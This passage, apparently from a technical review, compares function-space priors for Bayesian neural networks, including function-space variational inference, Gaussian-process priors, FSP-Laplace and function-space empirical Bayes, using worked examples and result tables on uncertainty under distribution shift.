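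Rudner and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of context points: plain-colour images, made by filling each colour channel with the value of a random training pixel, and small photographs from the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset. The corrupted images had the second-mildest of five levels of corruption. All figures are percentages except the expected calibration error (ECE).

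| | Accuracy, ordinary images | ECE, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images | AUROC for detecting SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 93.2 | 0.043 | 78.9 | 94.7 |
| Mean-field inference on weights | 90.0 | 0.040 | 79.4 | 92.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6 | 0.040 | 80.1 | 92.4 |
| Function-space, plain colours | 93.4 | 0.034 | 80.8 | 94.8 |
| Function-space, CIFAR-100 | 93.6 | 0.026 | 81.2 | 98.1 |
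| Deep ensemble | 95.1 | 0.019 | 81.2 | 98.0 |

On corrupted images, a single function-space network matched the deep ensemble and was 2.3 percentage points more accurate than the MAP estimate. That gain is uncertain because the MAP figure alone has a standard error of 1.4 points. Plain-colour context images gave 1.9 of the 2.3 points, so most of the gain did not depend on realistic extra photographs.

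The function-space method and mean-field inference on weights both use independent Gaussians for the weights, so comparing them helps isolate the effect of moving the penalty from weights to functions. This change raised accuracy on ordinary images from 90.0 to 93.4 per cent, even with plain-colour context points. Cutting the weight penalty to a tenth raised accuracy only to 90.9 per cent, so a weaker penalty alone does not explain the function-space method's advantage.

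The results were different for detecting SVHN, a semantic shift. Training with plain-colour images improved on the MAP estimate by only 0.1 points, while training with CIFAR-100 improved on it by 3.4. The CIFAR-100 gain therefore came almost entirely from the extra photographs, which the other methods did not have. They gave the network thousands of real images on which it was trained to be uncertain. An ensemble of function-space networks trained with plain-colour images achieved a similar gain without the extra photographs, reaching 99.2 per cent.

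On Fashion-MNIST, plain images were much more useful, raising the AUROC for detecting MNIST digits from the MAP estimate's 87.0 per cent to 96.2 per cent. Linearised Laplace reached 95.6 per cent. Context points from KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, raised the AUROC to 99.8 per cent, but these characters resemble the digits that the network had to detect.

The corrupted CIFAR-10 results include only accuracy, so they do not show whether confidence fell by the right amount. Rotated MNIST digits provide some evidence. As the rotation angle increased, the function-space network's Brier score worsened the least of four methods, and its predictive entropy was clearly higher than the others'.

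### Results on retina scans

Rudner and colleagues also trained networks on the American retina scans and tested them on scans from both countries. They conclude that only Monte Carlo dropout did better than their method. This is true for single networks on the American scans when the system refers no cases to an expert. In that setting, the diagnostic AUROC was 91.4 per cent for dropout, 88.5 for the function-space method and 87.4 for MAP.

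The detailed results on the Indian scans, which are the covariate-shifted data, do not support that summary. The table gives percentages for the cases that remain after referral.

| | AUROC, none referred | AUROC, 70% referred | Accuracy, none referred | Accuracy, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 92.2 | 55.4 | 86.2 | 85.4 |
| Mean-field inference on weights | 91.4 | 93.0 | 84.1 | 92.7 |
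| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.0 | 65.3 | 86.8 | 88.2 |
| Function-space | 94.1 | 77.2 | 87.6 | 89.8 |

With no referrals, the function-space method was the most accurate of the four and had a marginally higher AUROC than dropout. After referral, mean-field inference on weights performed much better than the others. Its diagnoses were the least accurate overall, but its uncertainty better identified which shifted scans it would misdiagnose. The function-space penalty therefore improved predictions on new scans more clearly than it improved the model's ability to identify its own errors.

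### Weaknesses of the approximation

The largest divergence among a few random sets is usually far below the true supremum, and Rudner and colleagues call the estimate crude. Drawing more sets does not help in regions that the context distribution leaves out. The number of points per set also changes the strength of the prior. If twenty uncorrelated context points each add 1.82 to the penalty, the total is 36.4, although the prior at each point is the same. Rudner and colleagues choose the number of sets and the number of points per set using ordinary validation data, so their choices may not suit shifted inputs.

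Another common objection is that Jacobians are computationally demanding. Ortega, Masegosa and Nielsen (2026), for example, raise it in *Flow-Transformed Implicit Processes for Function-Space Variational Inference*. For ten context images, ten classes and 11 million weights, the full Jacobian has 1.1 billion entries and takes 4.4 gigabytes. The last-layer shortcut avoids storing it but introduces the error described above.

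Linearisation adds a further bias, which grows with the variance of the weights. In the earlier model $f(x)=e^tx$, if $t$ is standard normal, the output at $x=1$ has a mean of 1.65 and a variance of 4.67, but the linear approximation about $t=0$ gives 1 for both. If the variance of $t$ is only 0.01, the exact and linearised output variances agree to within 2 per cent. The approximation may therefore be worst for priors that are meant to be very uncertain far from the data.

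The linearised penalty is also not guaranteed to be at most the divergence between the weight distributions. The proof of that bound requires both distributions to pass through the same network, but here each has its own linearisation. In the network $w_2\,\text{ReLU}(w_1x)$, the Jacobian is zero when both weights are zero, so a prior centred there would have no variance after linearisation, and any uncertain prediction would have an infinite penalty. Rudner and colleagues avoid this by choosing a prior that gives high variance at the context points.

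Independent Gaussian weights may also limit the result. Foong and colleagues showed that such weights cannot represent extra uncertainty in a gap between training points when only the last layer of a shallow ReLU network is random. Rudner and colleagues cite later work that found no such limit in deeper networks, and consider their own results consistent with it. In *Bridging the Gap Between Variational Inference and Stochastic Gradient MCMC*, Wu, Xuan and Lu (2025) still list a tendency to underestimate the posterior variance among the main weaknesses of function-space variational inference.

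### Sampling instead of a fixed Gaussian

Wu and colleagues alternate between variational inference and sampling. They first fit a Gaussian over the weights, then draw weights from it and use them to start a random walk guided by the posterior over functions. Next, they fit an invertible transformation that turns the functions from the Gaussian into those from the random walk, and repeat. The final distribution need not be Gaussian, but fitting the transformation still relies on Rudner and colleagues' linearisation. Wu and colleagues also replace the KL divergence with a Wasserstein distance, which they can estimate from samples without densities.

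The earlier *Function Space Particle Optimization for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2019) represents the posterior by a set of particles, which it optimises directly. Rudner and colleagues note that the method has no explicit variational objective.

### Building the posterior from sampled functions

*Variational Implicit Processes* (2018) starts from priors that are easy to sample but have no usable density, which it calls implicit processes. A network with random weights is one example, and a simulator with random settings is another. The method draws $S$ functions $f_1,\dots,f_S$ from the prior, computes their mean $m(x)$ and represents every possible function as

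$$F(x)=m(x)+\sum_{s=1}^Sa_s\,\frac{f_s(x)-m(x)}{\sqrt{S-1}},\qquad a_s\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

This approximate prior has the same mean and covariance as the sampled functions. Variational inference then fits a Gaussian over the $S$ coefficients. The penalty is an ordinary KL divergence between Gaussians, which requires neither Jacobians nor context points.

However, the posterior can contain only combinations of the sampled functions. If the two samples are $x$ and $-x$, every function in the model is a straight line through the origin, whatever the data. When there are many more observations than coefficients, the data can determine nearly all the coefficients, and the variance then shrinks everywhere, including far from the training data.

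*Deep Variational Implicit Processes* stacks several layers of such models, partly because a Gaussian predictive distribution can be too restrictive. Ortega and colleagues keep one layer and replace the Gaussian over the coefficients with a normalising flow, an invertible network that reshapes Gaussian noise. The posterior can then be skewed or have several peaks, although every function is still a combination of the same samples.

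A later method removes that restriction. In *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes* (Ortega, Masegosa and Nielsen, 2026), each posterior function starts from a new draw $g$ from the prior. The method replaces its values at a few chosen inputs $Z$ by values $u$ and spreads the correction to other inputs:

$$f(x)=g(x)+k(x,Z)\,k(Z,Z)^{-1}\big[u-g(Z)\big].$$

The covariance $k$ comes from a stored set of prior samples. Training adjusts only the distribution of $u$, so the penalty again has a simple formula. Suppose the prior variance is 1, $g$ is −0.5 at the single chosen input, and $u$ is 1.5. At another input, where $g$ is 0.2 and the covariance with the chosen input is 0.9, the corrected value is $0.2+0.9\times2=2.0$. At an input with covariance 0, the function keeps its prior value. Far from the chosen inputs, the variance therefore returns to the prior variance, as in a Gaussian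 process.

Ortega and colleagues tested this on two forecasting tasks, in which the test inputs are times later than any in the training data. The first task was to forecast predator and prey numbers after a gap without observations, using a prior from a simulator. The second was to forecast electricity demand, using similar days from earlier years as the prior. Coverage is the share of true values inside the 90 per cent intervals.

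| | Predator and prey: error | Predator and prey: coverage | Electricity: error | Electricity: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 0.63 | 90% | 55.5 | 86% |
| Variational implicit process | 0.50 | 72% | 60.9 | 26% |
| With a normalising flow | 0.57 | 82% | 68.0 | 68% |
| Generalised Matheron | 0.32 | 90% | 49.1 | 87% |

The two methods that combine a fixed set of samples gave intervals that were too narrow, as expected if the data determine most of their coefficients. The new method kept the prior's coverage and reduced its error. On electricity demand, conditioning a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance gave almost identical error (48.4) and coverage (87 per cent), though the negative log-likelihood was higher (6.63 against 4.35). Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that for non-Gaussian priors their method preserves only the mean and covariance, and that it takes more computation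 than methods that fit only coefficients.

The forecasting tests do not include the methods of Sun and Rudner, but both appear in a comparison on nine standard regression datasets with random splits. Ortega and colleagues found that the new method had the lowest or joint lowest negative log-likelihood on seven of the nine. Sun and colleagues' method did better than Rudner and colleagues' on six, in one case by only 0.01. Rudner and colleagues had reported the opposite, with their own method ahead on five of six datasets, but they compared their best settings with Sun and colleagues' published figures. They also used networks with one hidden layer of 50 units, whereas Ortega and colleagues used two layers of 10. The ranking of the two methods therefore seems to depend heavily on architecture and tuning, even without a shift in the inputs.

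## Using a Gaussian process as the prior for a network

Rudner and colleagues derive their prior at the context points from a distribution over weights. With a Gaussian process prior, the user chooses the mean and covariance of the function values directly. The covariance function, or kernel, can express how smooth the function is, over what distance it varies and whether it repeats. These assumptions determine the predictions where there are no data.

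### What a kernel assumes

The squared-exponential (RBF) kernel, $k=\exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$, makes the function's values at two inputs nearly equal if the distance $d$ between the inputs is much smaller than the length scale $\ell$. A periodic kernel, $k=\exp(-2\sin^2(\pi d/p)/\ell^2)$, makes the function repeat with period $p$. Suppose the only observation is 2 at $x=0$, with prior mean 0, prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.1.

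| Kernel | Mean at $x=1$ | Variance at $x=1$ | Mean at $x=10$ | Variance at $x=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, $\ell=2$ | 1.60 | 0.29 | 0 | 1 |
| Squared exponential, $\ell=0.5$ | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0 | 1 |
| Periodic, $p=2$, $\ell=1$ | 0.25 | 0.98 | 1.82 | 0.09 |

The periodic kernel gives a confident prediction at $x=10$, five periods from the only observation. The confidence is justified if the function repeats, but if it doesn't, there is no data near $x=10$ to correct the prediction.

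The Matérn kernels add control over smoothness. The roughest in common use, Matérn-1/2, is $k=\exp(-d/\ell)$. With $\ell=1$, function values at two inputs 0.1 apart typically differ by 0.44 under this kernel and by 0.10 under the squared exponential.

### Why the divergence is infinite

In 2020, Burt and colleagues proved that a Gaussian process prior cannot be used directly in the variational objective of the previous section, because the KL divergence is infinite for almost any network.

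Take the model $f(x)=wx$, where $w$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and compare its values at $x=1$ and $x=2$ with a prior that makes them independent with variance 1. The two covariance matrices are

$$K_q=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_p=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Since $f(2)$ is always twice $f(1)$, the determinant of $K_q$ is zero. The divergence contains $\log(\det K_p/\det K_q)$, so it is infinite. The divergence is finite at either input alone, with a value of 0 at $x=1$ and 0.81 at $x=2$.

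The general proof has the same structure but does not require linearisation. A network with $P$ weights maps a $P$-dimensional space to its outputs, so the outputs it can produce at $P+1$ inputs form a set with zero volume, just as a curve has no area. The network's distribution gives this set probability 1, while a Gaussian process with an invertible covariance matrix at those inputs gives it probability 0, so the divergence is infinite in both directions. The proof assumes only that small changes to the weights cause proportionately small changes in the output, which holds for ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks.

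Related measures of difference between distributions do not help. The total variation distance, for example, is at its maximum of 1 for every distribution over the weights, so it cannot be used to rank them. Burt and colleagues add that a model with finitely many weights can still approximate a Gaussian process well in practice. The infinite value therefore indicates that the objective is unsuitable, but it is little evidence of how good the predictions are.

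The divergence is infinite, even though an estimate of it from fewer than $P+1$ context points can be finite. Sun and colleagues reported unstable training, which Cinquin and Bamler (2024) attribute to this problem in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*. Rudner and colleagues avoid the problem in theory by passing the prior and the posterior through the same architecture, though rounding errors can bring it back. *Approximating Measures on Function Spaces* (2026) states that, in general, the divergence is finite only if the approximating family is compatible with the reference distribution.

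### The regularised divergence

Cinquin and Bamler replace the KL divergence with a regularised version, which adds a constant to the diagonals of both covariance matrices. With $M$ context points $X$ drawn at random, they estimate it by

$$\text{KL}\Big(\mathcal N\big(m_q,\,K_q+\gamma MI\big)\,\Big\|\,\mathcal N\big(m_p,\,K_p+\gamma MI\big)\Big),$$

where $m_q$ and $K_q$ come from the linearised network, $m_p$ and $K_p$ come from the chosen Gaussian process, and $\gamma$ is positive. The factor $M$ is needed because the large eigenvalues of a covariance matrix grow in proportion to the number of points.

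Adding 0.1 to both diagonals in the example gives $K_q$ the eigenvalues 5.1 and 0.1, and makes both eigenvalues of $K_p$ equal to 1.1. The divergence is then

$$\tfrac12\Big[\frac{5.2}{1.1}-2+\log\frac{1.21}{0.51}\Big]\approx1.80.$$

Adding 0.01 instead gives 2.99, and each further tenfold reduction in $\gamma$ adds about 1.15. The result has no finite limit as $\gamma$ approaches zero, so the user has to choose $\gamma$.

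In this example, most of the increase is a constant that does not affect training. The variance of $w$ that minimises the divergence is 0.2 whatever the added amount. The amount matters more with a smooth prior. Suppose a network predicts 0.2 and −0.2 at two inputs 0.1 apart, and the prior is a squared exponential with $\ell=1$. The part of the divergence that depends on the means, $\tfrac12(m_q-m_p)^\top K_p^{-1}(m_q-m_p)$, is 8.0 with nothing added, 2.7 with 0.01 added and 0.38 with 0.1 added. With 0.1 added, the smooth prior therefore penalises this jump about as much as the rough Matérn-1/2 prior does with nothing added, where the same term is 0.42.

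Training works as in Rudner and colleagues' method, except that each step uses a single random set of $M$ context points and the regularised divergence. Cinquin and Bamler also use the linearised network in the likelihood, which made training more stable. Computing the divergence takes time proportional to $M^3$, and evaluating the linearised network takes about three times as long as an ordinary forward pass. On a dataset of 506 house prices with $M=100$, training took 44 seconds, compared with 36 seconds for Rudner and colleagues' method.

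They set $\gamma=10^{-10}$ in most experiments and recommend the largest $M$ that compute allows. In theory the estimation error shrinks as $1/\sqrt M$, but the bound also contains a factor of roughly $1/\gamma^3$, or $10^{30}$ at this setting, which makes it too loose to be useful in practice. In their tests, the estimate still settled quickly, except for very rough priors with a very small $\gamma$.

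On five small datasets where the exact Gaussian process posterior was available, the method came closer to that posterior on average than Sun and colleagues' method did. A sparse Gaussian process, which summarises the data by 100 chosen points, was much closer still on most of the datasets. On the concrete-strength data, the distance from the exact posterior was 0.050 for the method, 0.065 for Sun and colleagues' method and 0.013 for the sparse Gaussian process.

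### FSP-Laplace

Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-LAPLACE*, avoid computing a divergence at all. They train a single network with a penalty from the Gaussian process and then add a linearised Laplace step. With prior mean $\mu$ and kernel matrix $K$ at the context points $C$, training minimises

$$-\sum_n\log p(y_n\mid x_n,w)+\tfrac12\big(f(C,w)-\mu(C)\big)^\top K^{-1}\big(f(C,w)-\mu(C)\big).$$

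The penalty equals the mean part of the KL divergence, so it is 8.0 for the jump in the example above. As the context points fill the input space, the penalty approaches half the squared norm of $f-\mu$ in the kernel's function space and never exceeds that value. Training stays fast because each step uses a small, newly drawn set of context points.

The penalty can again be infinite if the network is too rough for the kernel. With one input variable, a ReLU network with any kink has infinite norm under the Matérn-3/2 kernel, though not under Matérn-1/2. The penalty is finite when computed at a finite set of context points, but it keeps growing as points are added near the kink. Cinquin and colleagues assume the network is smooth enough, and used tanh units in their regression experiments.

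After training, they linearise the network at the trained weights $w^*$. The penalty is then quadratic in the weights, and the posterior precision becomes

$$\Lambda=J_C^\top K^{-1}J_C+G,$$

where $J_C$ is the Jacobian at the context points and $G$ is the curvature from the training data. The first term replaces the $\lambda I$ of ordinary linearised Laplace. For $f(x)=wx$ with the identity prior at $x=1$ and $x=2$, it equals $1^2+2^2=5$, so the prior variance of $w$ is 0.2. The function then has prior variance 0.2 at $x=1$ and 0.8 at $x=2$, although the Gaussian process specified 1 at both. A third independent context point at $x=3$ would lower the variance of $w$ to 0.07. The network can only reproduce the part of the prior that its own features can express.

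This step needs many more context points than training does, because it has to capture the whole prior at once. Cinquin and colleagues used 25,000 for images. They avoid forming the large matrices:

1. The Lanczos algorithm finds a low-rank approximation of $K^{-1}$ with $r$ directions, using at most 500 iterations in the regression tests.
2. Multiplying by the Jacobian converts these into $r$ directions in weight space, and a matrix decomposition makes them orthogonal in time proportional to $Pr^2$.
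3. The method adds the training-data curvature within those directions and inverts the resulting $r\times r$ matrix.
4. It discards the directions with the largest variance until the posterior variance at every context point is no greater than the prior variance.

All other weight directions get zero variance. Cinquin and colleagues justify this by showing that, in four small tests, the precision outside the retained directions was at most 1.3 per cent of the total. However, directions with low precision have high variance. As with other low-rank methods, setting that variance to zero could make the network overconfident at inputs unlike the training inputs and context points.

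### Forecasts and currents away from the data

Two experiments tested FSP-Laplace under covariate shift with a well-understood kernel. In the first, the networks trained on the first 70 per cent of a monthly record of carbon dioxide levels at Mauna Loa, Hawaii, which began in 1974, then predicted the rest, up to 2024. The kernel combined several components known to suit this series, and every network also received a sine and cosine of the date as inputs. In the second, the networks estimated ocean currents at 544 grid points in the Gulf of Mexico from 20 velocity measurements. Both the kernel and the networks incorporated a physical decomposition of fluid flow.

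The table gives the mean squared error and the expected log-likelihood, for which higher is better.

| | Carbon dioxide: error | Carbon dioxide: log-likelihood | Currents: error | Currents: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSP-Laplace | 8.9 | −6,015 | 0.017 | 0.28 |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 38.4 | −13,595 | 0.018 | −35.3 |
| Linearised Laplace | 28.3 | −16,140 | 0.032 | −126,845 |
| Exact Gaussian process | 35.7 | −2,124 | 0.013 | −0.51 |

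On carbon dioxide, FSP-Laplace had a quarter of the error of a Gaussian process with the same kernel, so the network and the prior together extrapolated better than the prior alone. On the currents, the Gaussian process had the lowest error. Cinquin and Bamler suggest that the physical kernel described the flow so well that the network's tendencies made the predictions worse. They also tested the regularised divergence on the same currents with a smaller network and got an error of 0.021 and a log-likelihood of −6.6, compared with 0.034 and −22.7 for Rudner and colleagues' method.

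The log-likelihoods say less about epistemic uncertainty than they appear to. For Gaussian noise, Cinquin and Bamler give the formula

$$-\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2)-\frac{(y-f(x,w^*))^2+V(x)}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Epistemic variance $V(x)$ can only lower this score, even where the prediction is badly wrong. At such points, a larger variance would raise the likelihood of the averaged prediction, which is the score used in earlier sections. The very low scores on the carbon dioxide data mean that the assumed noise $\sigma^2$ was far too small for the later years, as Cinquin and colleagues acknowledge for the networks. This scoring method may also help explain why the plain MAP network, which has no epistemic variance, had the best average rank on eleven standard regression datasets.

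Both papers also report experiments with rotated MNIST and Fashion-MNIST test images, in which predictive entropy rose with the angle of rotation. They describe this as the behaviour of a well-calibrated model, but neither compares the entropy with the accuracy at each angle, so the rise may have been too large or too small.

### The kernel and the network have to match

A kernel's assumptions constrain the network only where there are context points. For example, FSP-Laplace with a periodic kernel produced periodic functions within the range of its context points, but nothing constrains them to repeat outside that range.

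The results also depend on the network's architecture. In Cinquin and Bamler's tests, small ReLU networks underfitted with a smooth prior and lost almost all their uncertainty with a rough one, whereas small tanh networks worked with most standard kernels. Rough priors also required more context points. On a one-dimensional problem, ten were enough for the squared exponential kernel, while Matérn-1/2 required about a hundred.

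In both papers, the kernel's settings were usually chosen by maximising the marginal likelihood of the training labels. As with the prior precision in linearised Laplace, data from familiar inputs may give little information about which setting suits shifted inputs. In the first table of this section, the two squared-exponential kernels differ greatly at $x=1$, but they give the same marginal likelihood for a single observation at $x=0$.

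### Choosing a kernel for images

Standard kernels measure the distance between images pixel by pixel, which often doesn't reflect how much their content differs. Suppose the images have 784 pixels, scaled so that each pixel has variance 1, and the kernel is a squared exponential with $\ell=28$. Brightening every pixel by 1 gives a squared distance of 784 and a correlation of 0.61 with the original. Turning a 3 into an 8 by changing 50 pixels by 2 each gives a squared distance of 200 and a correlation of 0.88. Under this prior, brightening the image therefore changes the label more, on average, than replacing the digit. Cinquin and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to find good function-space priors for such high-dimensional inputs.

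Their image results suggest that the choice of context points mattered more than the choice of kernel. The table shows how accurately a threshold on uncertainty separated ordinary test images from those of the other dataset, which is a test of semantic shift. For the regularised method, the noise images were mixed with training images.

| Method and context points | Trained on MNIST | Trained on Fashion-MNIST |
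|---|---|---|
| Regularised divergence, noise | 92.1% | 85.3% |
| Regularised divergence, KMNIST characters | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| FSP-Laplace, noise | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| FSP-Laplace, KMNIST characters | 97.7% | 99.4% |
| Linearised Laplace, no context points | 90.7% | 80.1% |

With noise images, FSP-Laplace was no better than linearised Laplace with its ordinary weight prior. Cinquin and Bamler report only 77.9 per cent for Rudner and colleagues' method with KMNIST context points on Fashion-MNIST, but Rudner and colleagues reported an AUROC of 99.8 per cent for the same task. The gap may be due to the reimplementation or its settings, so the lower figure may not show that the Gaussian process prior is a great advantage.

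Baseline results varied just as much on tabular data. In a test of whether uncertainty could separate house-price data from unrelated song data, linearised Laplace was 56 per cent accurate in Cinquin and Bamler's paper and 91 per cent accurate in the FSP-Laplace paper. The regularised method's 89 per cent is a large improvement on the first figure but slightly below the second.

A deep kernel addresses the problem with pixel distances by applying a squared exponential kernel to features that a network has learned. It assumes that the function is simple and smooth in the learned feature space, as *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes. Like a last-layer method, a deep kernel misses shifts that leave those features unchanged.

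### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Near-Optimal Approximations for Bayesian Inference in Function Space* (2025) builds its prior from a kernel $k$ and a distribution of inputs $\nu$. The resulting covariance is

$$r(x,x')=\int k(x,\xi)\,k(\xi,x')\,d\nu(\xi),$$

and the paper warns that the prior can be poor if $\nu$ differs greatly from the distribution of the data. Matching $\nu$ to the training data carries a risk of its own under covariate shift. If $\nu$ is concentrated at 0 and $k$ is a squared exponential with $\ell=1$, the prior variance is 1 at $x=0$ but only 0.0001 at $x=3$. The model would then be almost certain of the function's value at $x=3$ before seeing any data.

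*Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) extends Tran and colleagues' method, which fits the weight prior to a Gaussian process, by also learning the activation functions. With a Matérn-5/2 target and 1 or 16 input variables, learning both the weight prior and the activations gave a much closer match, whereas learning the activations alone was generally not enough. Inference is then over weights, which avoids the infinite divergence.

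Weber and colleagues' library, *laplax* (2025), makes these priors easier to try by including FSP-Laplace. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) uses a prior built from two squared-exponential kernels for networks that infer a simulator's settings from its output.

Lee, Koo and Kim (2026), in *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction*, apply a Gaussian process penalty to a network that models ship movements. The network predicts the rates of change of a ship's position, speed and course, and a numerical solver turns these into a path. A Gaussian process prior on whole paths would be intractable, so they penalise these rates at a few dozen chosen states. They keep the ordinary KL penalty on the weights and add a finite term, the average of $\tfrac12f^\top K^{-1}f$ over the weight distribution.

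They tested 40 ten-minute forecasts in New York harbour, on ships that were not in the training set. The average position error was 3.03 km with the weight prior alone, and 2.66 km with the added penalty and the chosen states concentrated near turns and slowdowns. The negative log-likelihood did not improve (18.90 without the penalty, 18.96 with it), but a score that combines accuracy and uncertainty improved from 1.51 to 1.41 km. The errors varied widely between ships, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 1.8 km, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain.

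The added penalty also cannot make the network less certain where data are missing. The average of $f^\top K^{-1}f$ over the weights increases with the variance of $f$, so the penalty pushes the variance at the chosen states towards zero. A KL divergence also contains a log-determinant term that counters this effect and keeps the variance close to the prior's.

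## Adding a penalty on predictions to ordinary training

*Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* (Rudner et al., 2023) introduced function-space empirical Bayes, which adds a similar quadratic penalty to the ordinary training of a single network. The penalty pulls the network's outputs at the context points towards zero, which in a classifier makes the class probabilities nearly equal. Empirical Bayes methods use data to construct the prior, and here those data are the context points.

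### Using Bayes' rule twice

The derivation starts with an auxiliary problem in which every output at every context point has an invented label of zero. The weights have their usual Gaussian prior $p(w)$. The likelihood treats the zeros as noisy observations of the network's outputs, with noise correlated between similar inputs.

A second network, whose weights never change, determines which inputs count as similar. It can be a pretrained network or simply one with random starting weights. Removing its last layer leaves a vector of features for each input. Stack these vectors for the context points $C$ in a matrix $\Phi$. A random linear function of the features plus independent noise then has covariance

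$$K=\tau_1\Phi\Phi^\top+\tau_2I,$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ set the two variances. With $f_k(C,w)$ for the values of the trained network's $k$-th output at the context points, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(w\mid C,0)\;\propto\;p(w)\prod_k\mathcal N\big(0;\,f_k(C,w),\,K\big).$$

This distribution favours small weights that also produce outputs near zero at the context points. The second step uses it as the prior for the real training data. Taking the negative logarithm and dropping constants gives the training loss:

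$$-\sum_n\log p(y_n\mid x_n,w)+\frac\lambda2\lVert w\rVert^2+\frac12\sum_kf_k(C,w)^\top K^{-1}f_k(C,w).$$

The first two terms are the ordinary training loss and weight decay. The third is half the squared distance of the predictions from zero, measured on a scale set by $K$. FSP-Laplace uses a penalty of the same form in training, but its covariance comes from a kernel the user chooses.

Because $K$ doesn't depend on the trained weights, the method needs neither Jacobians nor a linear approximation. Each step draws new context points and passes them through both networks. This made training take about 2.5 to 3 times as long as standard training.

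Rudner and colleagues also derive a variational version with a Gaussian over the weights, and use it in their experiments. But they fix the variance of every weight at $10^{-20}$, a standard deviation of $10^{-10}$. For a weight near 0.2, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 150 times further apart than that, so rounding would remove the noise, and in practice the method trains one set of weights.

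### A penalty on disagreement

Suppose two context points have the same fixed features, with squared length 3, and $\tau_1=\tau_2=1$. Then

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad K^{-1}=\frac17\begin{pmatrix}4&-3\\-3&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Outputs of $(2,2)$ have a squared distance of $8/7\approx1.14$ from zero, and outputs of $(2,-2)$ have one of 8. The penalty is therefore seven times as large when the two similar inputs have opposite outputs as when they have equal outputs. If their features were perpendicular, $K$ would be $4I$ and both pairs of outputs would have a squared distance of 2.

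The difference arises because one change to the linear function can move both outputs together, but only the independent noise, which has variance 1, can move them apart. The penalty therefore discourages confident predictions, especially those that change abruptly between inputs with similar features.

In a ten-class problem with one context point of variance 4, a logit of 6 for one class and 0 for the others gives 98 per cent confidence and adds 4.5 to the loss. Halving the logit lowers the confidence to 69 per cent and the penalty to 1.1. The network can lower this penalty only by changing its prediction, whereas function-space variational inference can also lower its penalty by raising the variance and leaving the mean alone.

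### Results of the original method

Rudner and colleagues trained each 18-layer network five times. For context points, they used KMNIST characters with Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100 photographs with CIFAR-10. They also took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and adapted it to CIFAR-10. All columns except the last are for ordinary test images.

| | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error | Detection AUROC |
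|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, MAP | 93.8% | 0.26 | 3.6% | 94.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, with penalty | 94.1% | 0.19 | 1.8% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, MAP | 94.9% | 0.21 | 3.0% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10, with penalty | 95.1% | 0.20 | 2.1% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained, MAP | 96.2% | 0.13 | 3.2% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained, with penalty | 96.2% | 0.11 | 1.3% | 98.9% |

The penalty improved calibration in all three cases without lowering accuracy, and it helped most with the pretrained network. However, the MAP networks were trained without the context images, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the extra data.

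To test the penalty under covariate shift, Rudner and colleagues trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on noisy, pixelated and blurred ones, at five intensities. Accuracy was similar with and without the penalty, but selective prediction was often better with it, as measured by the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of images referred to an expert. Since overall accuracy was about equal, a larger area means that the penalised network was better at giving its wrong answers low confidence. The area does not measure whether confidence matched accuracy on those images.

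On ordinary images the same measure hardly changed, rising from 99.3 to 99.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and falling from 98.9 to 98.8 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, the penalised network was better calibrated than the MAP network but less accurate.

For the Fashion-MNIST detection test, the paper gives the unfamiliar images as KMNIST in its text but as MNIST in the caption of its results table. If the text were right, the network would have been tested on the dataset that supplied its context points, and the 99.9 per cent result would be unremarkable. Rudner and colleagues list the test sets as MNIST and SVHN on the slides for their conference talk, so the unfamiliar images were very probably from MNIST, a different dataset from the one that supplied the context points. The context characters still resemble the digits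 that the network had to detect, as in the tests of function-space variational inference.

### Heavier tails

Hao and Kuruoglu (2026), in *Function-Space Empirical Bayes Regularisation with Student’s t Priors*, replace both Gaussians in the auxiliary problem, over weights and over outputs, with Student's t distributions, which have heavier tails. They do this because the weights and outputs of trained networks are often heavy-tailed. The degrees-of-freedom parameter, $\nu$, controls how heavy the tails are, and the distribution approaches a Gaussian as $\nu$ grows.

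Let $d^2=f^\top K^{-1}f$ be the squared distance for one output at $M$ context points. The penalty changes from $\tfrac12d^2$ to

$$\frac{\nu+M}2\log\Big(1+\frac{d^2}{\nu-2}\Big).$$

For the two similar context points above, with $\nu=5$, the penalties are:

| Outputs | Squared distance | Gaussian penalty | Student's t penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,2)$ | 1.14 | 0.57 | 1.13 |
| $(2,-2)$ | 8 | 4 | 4.55 |
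| $(20,-20)$ | 800 | 400 | 19.6 |

The new penalty has a larger derivative with respect to $d^2$ than the Gaussian penalty when $d^2$ is below $M+2$, and a smaller one above it, for any value of $\nu$. Extreme outputs at a few context points therefore influence training less than they would under the Gaussian penalty. However, these outputs may be exactly the overconfident predictions that the penalty is supposed to correct.

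With these priors, the KL divergence to a Gaussian over the weights has no closed form, so Hao and Kuruoglu use Monte Carlo dropout as the approximate posterior. Each training step averages the loss over ten random dropout patterns, and each prediction averages ten forward passes. The fixed features come from a network with random weights.

### How much the prior contributes

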